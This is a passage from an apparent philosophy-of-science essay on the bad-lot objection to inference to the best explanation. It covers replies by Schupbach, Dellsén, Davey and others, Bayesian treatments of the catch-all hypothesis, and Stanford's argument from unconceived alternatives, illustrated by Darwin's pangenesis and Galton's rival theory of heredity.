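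Even if the whole argument worked, it would not show whether to believe a particular theory. Lipton admits that scientists sometimes fail to think of an answer that is even approximately right, and claims only that this could not always happen if they rank reliably. Leverrier's background theories were good enough for him to predict Neptune, but the hypotheses he considered for Mercury's orbit still did not include the true one. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, makes the related point that even if most lots contain the truth, this helps in a given inquiry only if there is reason to think that inquiry typical.

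Lipton suggests that the same argument works against critics who say that every theory has equally well-supported rivals, including some that nobody has thought of. These critics allow that scientists rank theories correctly but say that the ranking contains many ties. Lipton replies that even a ranking with ties is reliable only if the background theories are mostly true. Dellsén's distinction is an answer to this reply too, because two theories can be tied on the evidence whether or not the background theories are true.

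### Form and content

Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that van Fraassen faults IBE for failing to do something that no kind of inference could do. He distinguishes the form of an inference, its general pattern, from its content, which is whatever people fill the pattern in with. In "Either Bill is drunk or he's stupid; he isn't stupid; so he's drunk", the form is "p or q; not q; so p" and the content is the statements about Bill.

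In Schupbach's example of IBE, Bill comes home late at night, knocks things over and slurs every word. There are three hypotheses in the lot:

- Bill is drunk.
- Bill has very recently developed a cognitive disorder.
- Bill is pretending to be drunk.

Suppose the hypothesis that a man is drunk explains his behaviour better than the other hypotheses considered. By inference to the best explanation (IBE), we conclude that he is drunk. Schupbach counts the lot, meaning the set of hypotheses considered, as part of the inference's content, because the lot changes from one use of IBE to the next.

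Schupbach argues that people should evaluate IBE the way logicians evaluate modus ponens ("if p then q; p; so q"). Someone who uses modus ponens with false premises may well reach a false conclusion, but logicians do not count this against the form. They ask only whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Schupbach says that people evaluating IBE should likewise assume that its content is good, or they will mistake a fault in the content for a fault in the form. He takes good content to include a lot that contains the truth. On this view, a bad lot is no more of a problem for IBE than a false premise is for modus ponens.

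Dellsén replies that the comparison fails because the hypotheses in the lot are not premises. The premise is only that one of them explains the evidence better than the others, and this can be true even if all of them are false. Suppose that Bill's housemates know he has diabetes and hardly ever drinks. His blood sugar has fallen dangerously low, which can make people stumble and slur their words, but the housemates do not make the connection. Both premises can still be true, because Bill is behaving as described and drunkenness may well be the best of the three explanations. But given everything the housemates know, he is probably not drunk. The same problem arises for the prank explanation of the missing cheese.

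Modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. An inference like IBE need not meet that standard, but Dellsén holds it to a weaker one from a textbook by Brian Skyrms, on which the conclusion of a good non-deductive inference is probably true if its premises are true. Bill's housemates start with true premises and reach an improbable conclusion, so IBE does not meet even this weaker standard.

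Schupbach could insist that the only fair test of IBE is how well it works when the lot contains the truth. Dellsén answers that some terrible inferences would pass such a test. Suppose someone has proposed ten hypotheses and researchers have refuted nine. It would be foolish to conclude that the tenth is true, since this person is nearly always wrong. But if we assume that at least one of the ten is true, it must be the tenth, so the inference passes. The same happens with the deductive fallacy "if H1 then H2; so H2". If we assume that H1 or H2 is true, H2 does follow from the premise, and the fallacy looks valid.

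Dellsén is right, and Schupbach concedes more than he seems to notice. He agrees with van Fraassen that IBE gives people no reason to think that their lot contains the truth. He denies adding a third premise to IBE, that the truth is in the lot, but suggests that this premise may have been implicit all along, because people would hardly infer the best explanation unless they were already convinced that the true one was among the options. Van Fraassen said much the same thing, that IBE applies only when someone already believes this, and that it cannot justify the belief. The third premise would make the housemates' inference much better, but they would need a reason to believe it, and comparing the three explanations would not give them one.

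Schupbach allows that critics could apply the objection to particular inferences, such as those of scientific realists, by arguing that realists are choosing from bad lots. He considers this version more convincing and does not try to answer it. But he thinks it would be an objection to realists' hypotheses rather than to inference to the best explanation.

Davey tries to defend a version of Schupbach's idea against Dellsén. He suggests that IBE preserves justification, so anyone justified in believing that H is the best available explanation is also justified in believing H. He compares this to the principle that anyone justified in believing "A and B" is justified in believing A, which holds because A follows logically from "A and B". But he argues that a principle about justified belief can be correct without such a logical basis, so defenders of IBE don't have to show that the available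 hypotheses usually include the true one.

But he admits that the principle is false as it stands. He imagines waking up to a mess in a kitchen that he shares with two roommates. He immediately blames the one he is on bad terms with, and he is so angry that he never considers the other, although a moment's calm thought would show him that the other is just as likely to have made the mess. His explanation is plausible, since any roommate might leave a mess. It also counts as much better than any other explanation he has considered, because he has considered no others. The principle therefore implies that he is justified in blaming the first roommate, but he clearly isn't.

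Davey considers replying that he was justified until he thought of the other roommate. He rejects this because anger can make people believe things without justification, and a theory of justification should allow for that. Requiring people to consider some minimum number of explanations would not help either, since an angry person could think of seven bad explanations before the obvious one. He instead requires the winning explanation to beat every easily available alternative, including those a calmer person would soon think of. But this revises IBE, so Davey agrees with Dellsén that the usual version fails.

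### Ideal and ordinary reasoners

As explained earlier, Shaffer attributes to van Fraassen an assumption that the bad-lot objection does not depend on. The criticism also fails against a version of the objection that includes the assumption.

Shaffer reconstructs the objection as follows:

1. When people use IBE, the truth is always more likely to be among the hypotheses they have not considered.
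2. If so, it is irrational to accept the conclusion of any actual use of IBE.
3. So it is irrational to accept the conclusion of any actual use of IBE.

Shaffer then applies the argument to ideal and ordinary reasoners. The first premise is false of the ideal reasoner, who has considered every possible explanation. He accepts that premise for the ordinary reasoner but rejects the second, because he thinks it is rational for her to infer the best explanation she knows. He concludes that both premises seem true only because van Fraassen judges ordinary reasoners by the standard for ideal ones.

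But the second premise is true of ordinary reasoners too. In Shaffer's own formulation, the conclusion of IBE is that the best theory is likely to be true. Suppose an ordinary reasoner accepts the first premise and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the truth is outside her lot. Then the theories in her lot share the remaining 0.4, so the best of them cannot have a probability above 0.4. If she also concludes that this theory is likely to be true, she contradicts herself. She can see the contradiction with simple arithmetic, without an ideal reasoner's knowledge of every possible theory.

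Shaffer's defence of the ordinary reasoner is also partly circular. He defines a rational reasoner as one who applies the principles of IBE competently, so accepting the conclusions of IBE is rational for her by definition. But van Fraassen was asking whether those principles justify belief.

According to Shaffer, a critic who claims only that an *ideal* reasoner would reject these conclusions is making the trivial point that they might change if someone thought of a new hypothesis. But a provisional belief can be very probable. The householder should stop believing there was a burglar if the police call to apologise, but until then she may reasonably be confident. Van Fraassen disputes that ranking alone can justify this confidence.

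Dellsén lists Shaffer's paper among the defences of unrevised IBE, but all the replies he cites to such defences appeared before that paper. Davey's kitchen example is a good counterexample to Shaffer's standard, though Davey does not use it that way. The angry roommate has formulated only one explanation, so it is automatically the most likely one he has formulated, and by Shaffer's standard he may rationally believe it.

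## Rules that allow for hypotheses nobody has stated

Philosophers who accept the bad-lot objection have tried to repair IBE. Some demand more of the winning hypothesis before anyone believes it, while others settle for something less than belief. A third group adds to every lot the hypothesis that all the stated ones are false.

### Asking more of the winner

Alan Musgrave suggested in 1988 that people should infer the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory, meaning good enough in its own right. Under this rule, the listener in the vanished cheese example should believe none of the three explanations and keep thinking, because even the best of them, the prank, is poor.

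Many philosophers have followed Musgrave, but Dellsén complains that nobody has offered anything resembling an account of what makes an explanation satisfactory. People can rank two hypotheses just by judging that one is simpler or explains more, but to apply Musgrave's condition they need an absolute scale for each virtue, such as simplicity or scope, a way to combine these into one score, and a pass mark. Davey points out that the pass mark is also hard to set. If it is so high that any hypothesis reaching it already deserves belief, comparing the hypothesis with its rivals adds nothing. If it is too low, far-fetched explanations will pass.

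Musgrave's condition protects people from explanations that look bad, but even a well-placed pass mark would not have helped Leverrier. His case for Vulcan was about as good as his case for Neptune, so Vulcan would probably meet any pass mark that Neptune meets.

Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, goes further and denies that comparison is what justifies belief in an explanation. Scientists often have only one explanation for a range of phenomena, and he thinks they can be justified in believing it if it is very good. They can also have several explanations and be justified in believing none. What matters, on his view, is how well an explanation meets the special standards of its field and four general criteria, the first three of which come from the philosopher Paul Thagard:

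- Consilience: it explains facts of different kinds.
- Simplicity: it needs few extra assumptions.
- Analogy: it resembles explanations of similar things.
- Conservatism: it requires few changes to what people already believe.

Iranzo illustrates consilience with an example from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. Someone sees a man in a black suit and white collar and infers that he is a Catholic priest. Seeing him in the same clothes every morning adds little support for this explanation, but discovering that he knows Latin supports it much more, because that is a new kind of fact.

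The example suggests that rival explanations matter. The man's knowledge of Latin is good evidence that he is a priest because few other men who dress like him know it. If everyone in town had learned Latin at school, his knowing it would add almost no support, even though his being a priest would explain it just as well. To judge how strongly a fact supports an explanation, people have to consider how likely the fact would be if the explanation were false.

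Iranzo admits that his proposal is vague and that he has not shown that explanations meeting his criteria tend to be true. Without such an argument, he says, a good explanation may be arbitrarily far from the truth. He regards this as a more general worry than the bad-lot objection, but it leaves realists without the reason for belief they were looking for.

### Explanations within easy reach

Davey requires the winning explanation to beat every easily available explanation, including those that have not occurred to the person making the inference. An explanation is easily available if, for example, it is in a textbook at hand or a physicist friend could supply it. Ptolemy's astronomy was easily available to the ancient Greeks, but general relativity was not. An expert who has searched hard may be justified in believing that a hypothesis beats all the easily available alternatives, even if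 she has not listed every one.

In an earlier draft, *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey claimed that this condition was enough to deal with all bad lots. In the final version he accepts that it is not, because people can search carefully and still not be justified in thinking they have found the truth. He imagines a woman looking for Bigfoot in a large forest, at a time when even experts know little about its wildlife. She searches day and night, in different seasons and with hidden cameras, but finds nothing. The best easily available explanation is that Bigfoot does not live there. But the forest keeps surprising her, and for all she knows it contains animals that can flee faster than any she has met. Davey concludes that she is not yet justified in believing that Bigfoot does not live there. He takes a similar view of string theory, even though it may be the best available account of quantum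 gravity.

He therefore adds the condition that people must be justified in believing that the hypothesis would *remain* the best easily available explanation if scientific inquiry continued freely. This covers hypotheses that nobody has thought of, since future research may make them easily available. The inquiry must be free because otherwise a dictator could make a theory more credible by banning research.

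Mercury's orbit is a good test of this rule because its true explanation was not easily available in 1859. General relativity depended on physics and mathematics that mostly did not exist yet. Leverrier could reasonably claim that Vulcan was better than anything within reach, so only the added condition could rule it out. That condition concerns what Leverrier was justified in believing at the time, so he could have met it even though Vulcan did not remain the best explanation. Davey says that successes like the prediction of Neptune, which Leverrier had made himself, make it very unlikely that any rival to Newton's law of gravitation, available or not, does as well.

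If the success of Newton's theory justified Leverrier in thinking that Vulcan would remain the best explanation, then Davey's rule allowed him to believe in a planet that does not exist. Davey could accept this, since justified beliefs are sometimes false. If the theory's success did not justify him, Leverrier needed some other reason to think that no better explanation would turn up. Either way, he had to judge how likely it was that he had missed a better explanation before he could apply the rule, and van Fraassen said that comparing hypotheses cannot supply that judgement.

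The rule also has an odd consequence, which Davey accepts. Suppose that an asteroid destroys the forest. Nobody can now discover anything new about its wildlife, so the investigator can be more confident that "no Bigfoot" will remain the best explanation. Davey's rule then makes it easier for her to be justified in believing that Bigfoot never lived there. He thinks that inquiry has reached a natural stopping point. But she learns nothing from the asteroid about which animals lived in the forest, so it is hard to see why she should become more confident about them.

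Davey also mentions what he calls the redundancy objection, that anyone with enough evidence to meet his conditions may already have enough to believe the hypothesis without IBE. He leaves open whether the objection succeeds. His rule may therefore avoid bad lots only because people can't apply it until they no longer need it.

### Working hypotheses

Dellsén would rather weaken the conclusion. He proposes that IBE mainly serves to pick out a working hypothesis around which scientists can organise further research. This is a partial return to Peirce, who thought that explanatory reasoning justifies accepting a hypothesis only in order to test it. The working hypothesis may well be false, but Dellsén argues that an investigator can do no better than to let the best hypothesis she has guide her research.

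Vulcan was a good working hypothesis. It gave astronomers somewhere to look, and they learned something when they found no planet there. Davey suggests that the Scottish physicist David Brewster treated Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light in roughly this way, as a working hypothesis that he considered extraordinarily successful but did not believe.

This proposal avoids the objection, but realists want to justify belief in electrons, and a scientist can adopt a working hypothesis without believing it. The proposal also would not satisfy Lipton's doctor, who has to know how likely a drug is to work.

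An investigator may also do better to look for new hypotheses than to follow her best one, depending on how likely her lot is to contain the truth. Even among the hypotheses she has, the best explanation may not be the one to test first. A doctor may begin by testing for a less likely disease because it is deadly and the test is cheap.

### A bonus for explaining

Retrenchment is a weaker rule, on which explaining the evidence well only makes a hypothesis more probable. It still links explanation to truth, but whether it works depends on how explaining the evidence raises that probability.

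The standard method for revising probabilities is Bayes's theorem. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the evidence arrives, and a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To find the new probabilities, one multiplies each prior by its likelihood and scales the results so that they add up to one. Van Fraassen took the defender of IBE to do all this and then give a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence.

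His objection, as Iranzo notes, is a Dutch-book argument. Arguments of this kind show that someone who follows a certain policy will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A simple case shows how it works. A coin has come from either a red bag or a blue bag, with equal probability. Coins from the red bag land heads 60% of the time, and coins from the blue bag 40%. If the coin lands heads on its first toss, Bayes's theorem raises the probability of the red bag from 0.5 to 0.6. Ann thinks that the red bag explains the result better, so her policy is to add a bonus and raise it to 0.7. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three bets, each of which she considers fair when she makes it:

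- Before the toss, Ann sells him a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the coin came from the red bag. They cancel the sale if the coin lands tails.
- Also before the toss, she bets $5 at even odds that the coin will land heads.
- If it lands heads, she buys an identical ticket from him for $70.

If the coin lands heads, the payouts on the two tickets cancel out. Ann has lost $10 on their prices and won $5 on the toss, so she is $5 down. If it lands tails, there are no tickets and she loses her $5 bet, which also leaves her $5 down.

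The argument works only against someone who has settled on the bonus in advance, and some philosophers doubt that a guaranteed loss of money shows anything about what to believe. Dellsén mentions Igor Douven, who rejects the argument itself, and others, including Weisberg, who reject the idea that people add a bonus for explanation at the end. For example, explanatory quality could affect the priors instead, and then the bookmaker would have nothing to exploit.

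But even if retrenchment survives this argument, it does not solve the problem of bad lots. Any probability that H1 gains has to come from other hypotheses. In the earlier example, H1 had a probability of 0.42 and its stated rivals had 0.18, so H1 cannot rise above 0.60 if the bonus comes only from those rivals. Raising it further means taking probability from the unstated hypotheses, which requires a reason to think that they do not explain the evidence as well as H1 does. That reason is needed even though van Fraassen overstated his case when he claimed that many of them do.

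### The catch-all hypothesis

One could keep the rule and add a catch-all hypothesis to the lot. The catch-all is the statement that none of the formulated hypotheses is true. Adding it makes any lot complete, so the probabilities of its hypotheses add up to one.

In *Vindication*, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony defends what he calls the tempering condition, that every seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of eventual acceptance. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon (1990) reports that Shimony also wanted to reserve a fairly high prior for the catch-all, because experience has shown that science is difficult and frustrating. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report instead that Shimony suggested not assigning the catch-all a number. On both accounts, he did not want the stated hypotheses to share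 all the probability.

The philosopher Paul Teller objected that it is a factual question whether serious proposals are more likely than other hypotheses to be close to the truth. Shimony agreed that experience must help answer it, but he thought experience alone could not, because scientific laws go far beyond any finite body of data. He added the practical argument that people who refuse to favour serious proposals over frivolous ones gain nothing and may lose the chance of systematic knowledge. This is a good reason to test serious proposals, just as the walker has a good reason to jump over the crevasse. But it does not show that the truth is probably among them, so it cannot determine how much probability to reserve for hypotheses nobody has stated.

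Suppose that someone settles this question and reserves half. H1 has a prior of 0.3, H2 has 0.2, and the catch-all has 0.5. New evidence then arrives, which has a probability of 0.8 if H1 is true and 0.2 if H2 is true. Let *x* be its probability if the catch-all is true. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.24 for H1, 0.04 for H2 and 0.5*x* for the catch-all, so the new probability of H1 is

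0.24 ÷ (0.28 + 0.5*x*).

The result depends heavily on *x*:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | New probability if *x* = 0.1 | New probability if *x* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| H2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Catch-all | 0.5 | *x* | 0.15 | 0.59 |

H1 is more likely true than false only if *x* is below 0.4. H1 and H2 don't determine whether it is, because each predicts only what to expect if it is true. Titelbaum (2024) makes the same point about general relativity. Physicists can calculate what the theory predicts for an experiment, but it is not clear what to expect if all we assume is that the theory is false.

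Salmon calls the likelihood on the catch-all utterly intractable. The catch-all is true if any of the unstated hypotheses is true, so its likelihood is an average of theirs, weighted by how probable each one is. This average is unknown even though some of the hypotheses would make the evidence certain. Calculating it would require knowing which theories scientists will think of later and how plausible they are, which Salmon says amounts to guessing the future history of science.

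Evidence can still suggest that a hypothesis is missing. In an example from Wenmackers and Romeijn, a food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if it does and a 20% chance if it does not. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive on her test strips. This result is 3.2 million times as probable without precautions as with them (0.2⁵ ÷ 0.01⁵). But it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, so she does not conclude that the restaurant lacks precautions. Contaminated strips would make five positive results certain, while a lack of precautions gives them a probability of 0.00032. Even if she had initially thought contamination a hundredth as likely as a lack of precautions, it would now be about 31 times as likely.

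The inspector became suspicious because her result was very improbable on both stated hypotheses. Such improbability is a useful sign, but it does not measure *x*. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, but its improbability alone is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

When the inspector thinks of the contaminated strips, Wenmackers and Romeijn would have her split the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, leaving the ratio between her original hypotheses unchanged. The philosopher John Earman had worried that under such a scheme each later theory gets a smaller share of what remains. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by representing the catch-all with a set of probability assignments rather than a single one. If *x* in the worked example could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of H1 could be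 anything from 0.31 to 0.86. This range represents the uncertainty without false precision, but it doesn't settle whether to believe H1.

### Retreating to ratios

Salmon avoids the problem by comparing only the stated theories. Dividing 0.24 by 0.04 shows that H1 is 6 times as probable as H2, whatever the value of *x*. The catch-all does not appear in the calculation, so nobody has to estimate its likelihood. Salmon thinks this suits science, where researchers usually choose between theories and do not abandon an old one until they have a replacement.

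Salmon acknowledges that the ratios only compare theories and do not measure how likely any single theory is to be true. The inspector's ratio of 3.2 million to one, for example, favoured a hypothesis that was probably false. Scientists can use Salmon's method to decide which theory to prefer, but van Fraassen had already accepted that they could do this.

An example in *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard 2015) suggests another way to leave out the catch-all, which is to calculate probabilities on the assumption that one of the stated hypotheses is true. Someone wants to measure the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might turn straight into gas, or it might behave like glass, in which case the question has no simple answer. Bayes's theorem gives probabilities for the possible melting points only on the assumption that it has one. In the worked example, H1 has a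 probability of 0.86 on the assumption that either H1 or H2 is true (0.24 ÷ 0.28). That number is correct, but people also need to know how probable the assumption is before they believe H1.

Salmon says that nineteenth-century scientists compared the wave and particle theories of light without seriously considering that both might be wrong. Brewster had discovered that certain gases absorb light at very precise wavelengths but let neighbouring wavelengths through, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. He could not see how the wave theory would explain this, but the particle theory he preferred could not explain it either. With hindsight, Salmon writes, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point", since the lines are closely connected with the problems about atoms that helped to overthrow classical physics. Brewster was right that the wave theory was missing something, but he had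 no better theory to offer. A ratio between the two theories would not have reflected his doubt, because the lines counted against both.

### The evidence for atoms

Scientists may sometimes be able to estimate the likelihood on the catch-all, or on most of it, without listing the hypotheses it contains. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that they do this with severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the test produces a result that would have been very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Davey quotes her comparison with a murder inquiry, in which a single test may rule out every suspect over six feet tall without anyone examining them one by one.

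Mayo's scientific example is Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. In the conventional story, which van Fraassen describes as part of the lore of scientific realists, the evidence for atoms and molecules was insufficient until Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century convinced scientists that they are real. Perrin wanted to know whether something outside the liquid was moving the particles. He argued that any outside cause would make them move in a coordinated pattern. His experiments would almost certainly have detected such a pattern, but he found only uncoordinated motion. He could therefore rule out outside causes, including those nobody had thought of.

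This is the best answer so far to the problem of the unknown likelihood, but its strength depends on how much prior probability the remaining unstated hypotheses have. Suppose that H1 in the worked example is the hypothesis that molecules cause the motion, and that the 0.5 reserved for the catch-all is split into 0.4 for outside causes and 0.1 for unstated causes within the liquid. If uncoordinated motion has a probability of only 0.01 given an outside cause, then H1's final probability is at least 0.62, even if every unstated cause within the liquid would make the evidence certain. If the two shares are reversed, H1's final probability could be as low as 0.35. Perrin's test eliminates one group of unstated hypotheses, but it does not show how much probability the others should have.

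The philosopher Sherri Roush argued that scientists had been ingenious enough to overcome the problem of unconsidered alternatives for the atomic hypothesis. Stanford (2009) disputes this in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*. He and Roush both think the most serious challenge to realism is that people cannot consider the full range of serious alternatives to a hypothesis, but they disagree about how many cases this affects. Stanford asks whether scientists tested the atomic hypothesis against all its serious rivals, so he does not need to deny that atoms exist. He doubts that Roush's strategy will generally, if ever, let scientists formulate and test a complete set of hypotheses about fundamental matters. He rejects her account of the atomic case mainly because of the historical evidence he had already gathered that scientists repeatedly fail to think of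 serious alternatives.

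## Stanford's argument from the history of science

Stanford collected this evidence in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Van Fraassen had argued only that the best available hypothesis may be the best of a bad lot. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly chosen from bad lots and probably still do. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Brigandt (2007) notes in a review of the book that philosophers had usually debated scientific realism with examples from physics.

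### The new induction

Stanford calls his argument a new induction over the history of science. It comes to this:

1. In almost every field, scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that the available evidence supported well.
2. Later research usually revealed radically different theories that the same evidence supported equally well.
3. Scientists today are probably in the same position.
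4. So our best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, and the fact that a theory beats its known rivals is not a good enough reason to believe it.

The first two steps are sweeping historical claims. Stanford writes, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this has happened "throughout the history of scientific inquiry and in virtually every scientific field". One of his examples is mechanics, where Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's, and Newton's to the theories physicists use today. Nobody in 1750 had thought of general relativity, but the astronomical measurements of the time supported it about as well as they supported Newton's theory, because the two theories' predictions differed too little for anyone to notice. The third step is an inference from the past to the present, which Stanford accepts is fallible.

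In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, an article from the same year, Stanford sets two conditions for his historical examples. The evidence of the time must have supported the missing theory well, and the theory must have been serious enough for a scientific community to accept it later. The second condition gives Stanford a partial answer to Kitcher's demand for an actual rival, because historians can produce rivals that earlier scientists missed. These rivals need not be true, since Newton's theory was an unconceived alternative to Descartes's even though physicists later replaced it too.

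Each of these ties was temporary. New evidence eventually favoured the later theory, but that theory was then tied with another unconceived rival. Stanford calls this pattern recurrent transient underdetermination. Novick and Scholl add in *Presume It Not* that the scientists in his examples did not recognise the ties. They knew of only one theory, so they could not decide to wait for better evidence to choose between two.

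The argument does not require rivals that fit all possible evidence, as Stanford had explained in 2001 in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*. Versions of Newton's mechanics that differ only in how fast the whole universe is moving are not very troubling. Newton's theory implies that nobody could ever have evidence about this speed, so a sensible physicist would make no claim about it, and most of what Newtonians believed would be true whichever version were true. The theories in Stanford's historical examples differ much more. If general relativity is right, gravity is a curvature of space and time, and Newtonians were wrong to think of it as a force.

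Stanford's argument also differs from an older one, the pessimistic induction. That argument concludes that successful present theories are probably false because many successful past theories were false. Realists can reply that present theories are far more successful than the old ones. Stanford's argument instead concerns the abilities of the people who think up theories. As Novick and Scholl put it, present theorists have the same limits as past ones, even though their theories may be better. A theory's success counts in its favor, but it does not show that anyone has considered all the serious rivals. Whether scientific communities have become better at finding rivals is a further question.

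### Remote domains

Stanford trusts some inferences by elimination. When the householder finds her lock broken, she can think of most of the likely explanations from her experience of burglars and relatives. People have much less to guide them in domains remote from the senses, where things are too small or distant to perceive, or processes are too fast or slow. Remoteness comes in degrees, and an amoeba, for example, is less remote than a quark.

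Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, lists claims that Stanford considers vulnerable, including that nothing travels faster than light, that spiders and humans share an ancestor, and that life began when self-replicating molecules formed in a chemical soup. The list shows that Stanford is not drawing van Fraassen's line between observable and unobservable things. Anyone present at the time could have seen at least some of the ancestors of spiders, but Stanford accepts the existence of things that people can see only with a microscope, because they can check the microscope against objects just large enough to see without it.

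It is harder to say exactly which inferences are safe. Stanford calls this "one of the hardest problems facing the contemporary philosophy of science" in a passage quoted in Marshall's 2021 handout, *Stanford: Chasing Duhem*. He later proposed that scientists' inferences are safer when they rely on what he calls projection, which means inferring that a cause already known to produce a certain effect produced similar effects elsewhere. For example, researchers can recreate some of the processes that turn dead animals into fossils, and then infer that the same processes produced ancient fossils. Novick and Scholl reply that different causes often have indistinguishable effects. Someone who projects a known cause onto a new case must therefore rule out other causes, and may not have thought of them all.

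### Pangenesis

Charles Darwin published his theory of heredity, pangenesis, in 1868 in *The provisional hypothesis of pangenesis*, a chapter of his book on domesticated animals and plants. He said it would bring together many facts that had no known connection. According to the theory, every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. The gemmules circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive organs, so that each egg or sperm contains gemmules from all over the body. In the offspring, they develop into cells like the ones they came from.

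Darwin used this mechanism to explain four kinds of facts:

- Resemblance: children are like their parents because they grow from their parents' gemmules.
- Acquired characters: like most biologists of his time, Darwin believed that offspring can inherit changes that happened during a parent's life. If use or injury changes a part of the body, that part throws off changed gemmules.
- Regrowth: some animals can replace a lost limb because gemmules gather where the limb was.
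- Reversion: a child may have a trait that its grandparents had and its parents lacked, because gemmules can lie dormant for generations.

In *An Examination of Weismannism* (1893), the biologist George Romanes, who had known and worked with Darwin, counted seven separate assumptions in pangenesis but thought that Darwin had argued ably for each by analogy. A begonia leaf can grow into a whole plant, for instance, which suggests that the material for making every part is present throughout the plant. Darwin also calculated that a cube of water one ten-thousandth of an inch across contains billions of molecules, to answer the possible objection that an egg is too small to hold thousands of millions of gemmules.

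Darwin was more confident about pangenesis in private than the word "provisional" suggests. He told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if the theory was "now stillborn it will, thank God, at some future time reappear". Novick and Scholl, who disagree with Stanford about much else, accept his evidence that Darwin believed the theory.

### The common-cause alternative

According to pangenesis, the parent's body is a cause of the child's body. The alternative, which philosophers call a common-cause theory, is that both bodies develop from the same inherited material, passed from generation to generation. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind. A mother and son may both have brown eyes because they carry copies of the same gene, not because her eyes helped to produce his.

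The two views are like two ways of copying a photograph. On Darwin's view, a child is like a photograph of a photograph, so a scratch on the original appears on the copy. On the common-cause view, parent and child are like two prints from one negative, so they look alike, but a scratch on one print does not appear on the other.

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, proposed a theory of this kind after trying to test pangenesis. In December 1869 he wrote to Darwin for help finding purebred rabbits (Pearson 1924, *Life of Francis Galton*). He transfused blood from other rabbits into silver-grey rabbits and then bred the silver-greys. If gemmules travelled in the blood, some of the young should have shown traits of the donors. Galton repeated the procedure for three generations, and the silver-greys still bred true.

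In *A Theory of Heredity* (1876), Galton also objected that if gemmules could pass freely through membranes, they would pass between a mother and her unborn child. The child would lose most of its father's gemmules and take in many of its mother's, and would later pass these on. People would then resemble their mothers' mothers far more than their other grandparents, but they do not.

In Galton's own theory, a fertilised egg contains a huge number of hereditary germs, which he collectively called the stirp. A few of these germs develop and form the body. The others stay latent, multiply, and produce the eggs or sperm for the next generation. The child's stirp therefore comes directly from its parents' stirps, and the parents' bodies contribute very little. Galton compared the stirp to a nation and the body to its parliament. When people from two nations found a colony, its parliament may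 resemble the parliaments at home, but only because the colonists came from the populations that elected those parliaments.

Galton could explain the same facts as Darwin:

| Fact | Pangenesis | Galton's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Children resemble their parents | Parents' body cells send gemmules to the eggs and sperm | Parent and child both develop from the same line of germs |
| Traits skip generations | Gemmules lie dormant | Germs stay latent |
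| Animals regrow lost limbs | Gemmules gather at the wound | Latent germs of every kind lodge throughout the body |
| Offspring seem to inherit acquired changes | Changed cells throw off changed gemmules | The same conditions change germs in the body and in the reproductive organs |

When breeders move thick-fleeced sheep to the tropics, the sheep and their lambs both lose wool. Darwin would say that the parents' changed skin threw off changed gemmules. Galton suggested, in the last and most ingenious of his explanations, that the climate acts on the germs in the skin and the reproductive organs at the same time. He pointed out that the lambs may begin to lose wool before their parents do. He thought that most other evidence for the inheritance of acquired characters was weak, and he allowed that germs from body cells occasionally reach the reproductive organs and settle there to explain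 the few cases that remained.

### Darwin's replies to Galton

In a letter of 3 November 1875, before Darwin had read the essay, Galton told him how their theories differed. He wrote that the reproductive cells form as early as any other part of the body and do not come from circulating germs, and that the body has only secondary importance in heredity. This did not help much. On 7 November, after reading a proof of the essay, Darwin wrote to Galton that he could not fully grasp, "only here & there conjecture", where they disagreed. Terms such as "stirp", "sept" and "residue" had confused him. In another letter that month he said that he still could not define "developed", "sterile" or "fertile" germs.

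Stanford takes Darwin's response to Galton as evidence that Darwin could not see the common-cause view as a serious possibility, even when Galton presented it to him. These November letters are weak evidence for that, because Galton may have written a confusing essay. Darwin reported that a member of his family, whom he considered more clear-headed than himself, found the essay just as puzzling.

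A letter from December, which Pearson also prints, is better evidence. By then Darwin's son George had explained the differences to him. Darwin conceded that gemmules might multiply mainly in the reproductive organs but still insisted that every part of the body sends out its own. He then offered what he thought was an objection to Galton. When two plants are crossed, the hybrid's leaves, hairs and flowers are often intermediate between those of the parents, and its buds can produce millions more buds that are intermediate in the same way. Darwin concluded that every part of the hybrid must be sending out hybrid gemmules.

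But a common-cause theory explains this equally well. All the cells in the hybrid, including those in its buds, come from one fertilised egg, which contains material from both parents. Galton replied the next day that any theory of hereditary particles could explain this. By this time Darwin knew that Galton had a different theory, but he still did not see how much that theory could explain.

Darwin also viewed the evidence differently from Galton. He wrote in November that new cases had left him with "not a shadow of doubt", probably about whether offspring inherit their parents' injuries. Frequent inheritance of injuries would favour pangenesis over a theory on which it is rare. But much of the evidence was poor. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard had performed operations that gave guinea pigs convulsions, and he reported that some of their young had convulsions too. Galton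 suspected that the young were imitating their parents. So whether the two theories were tied in 1875 depends on whether one counts the evidence as Darwin understood it or only the evidence he was right to trust.

### Galton and Weismann as further cases

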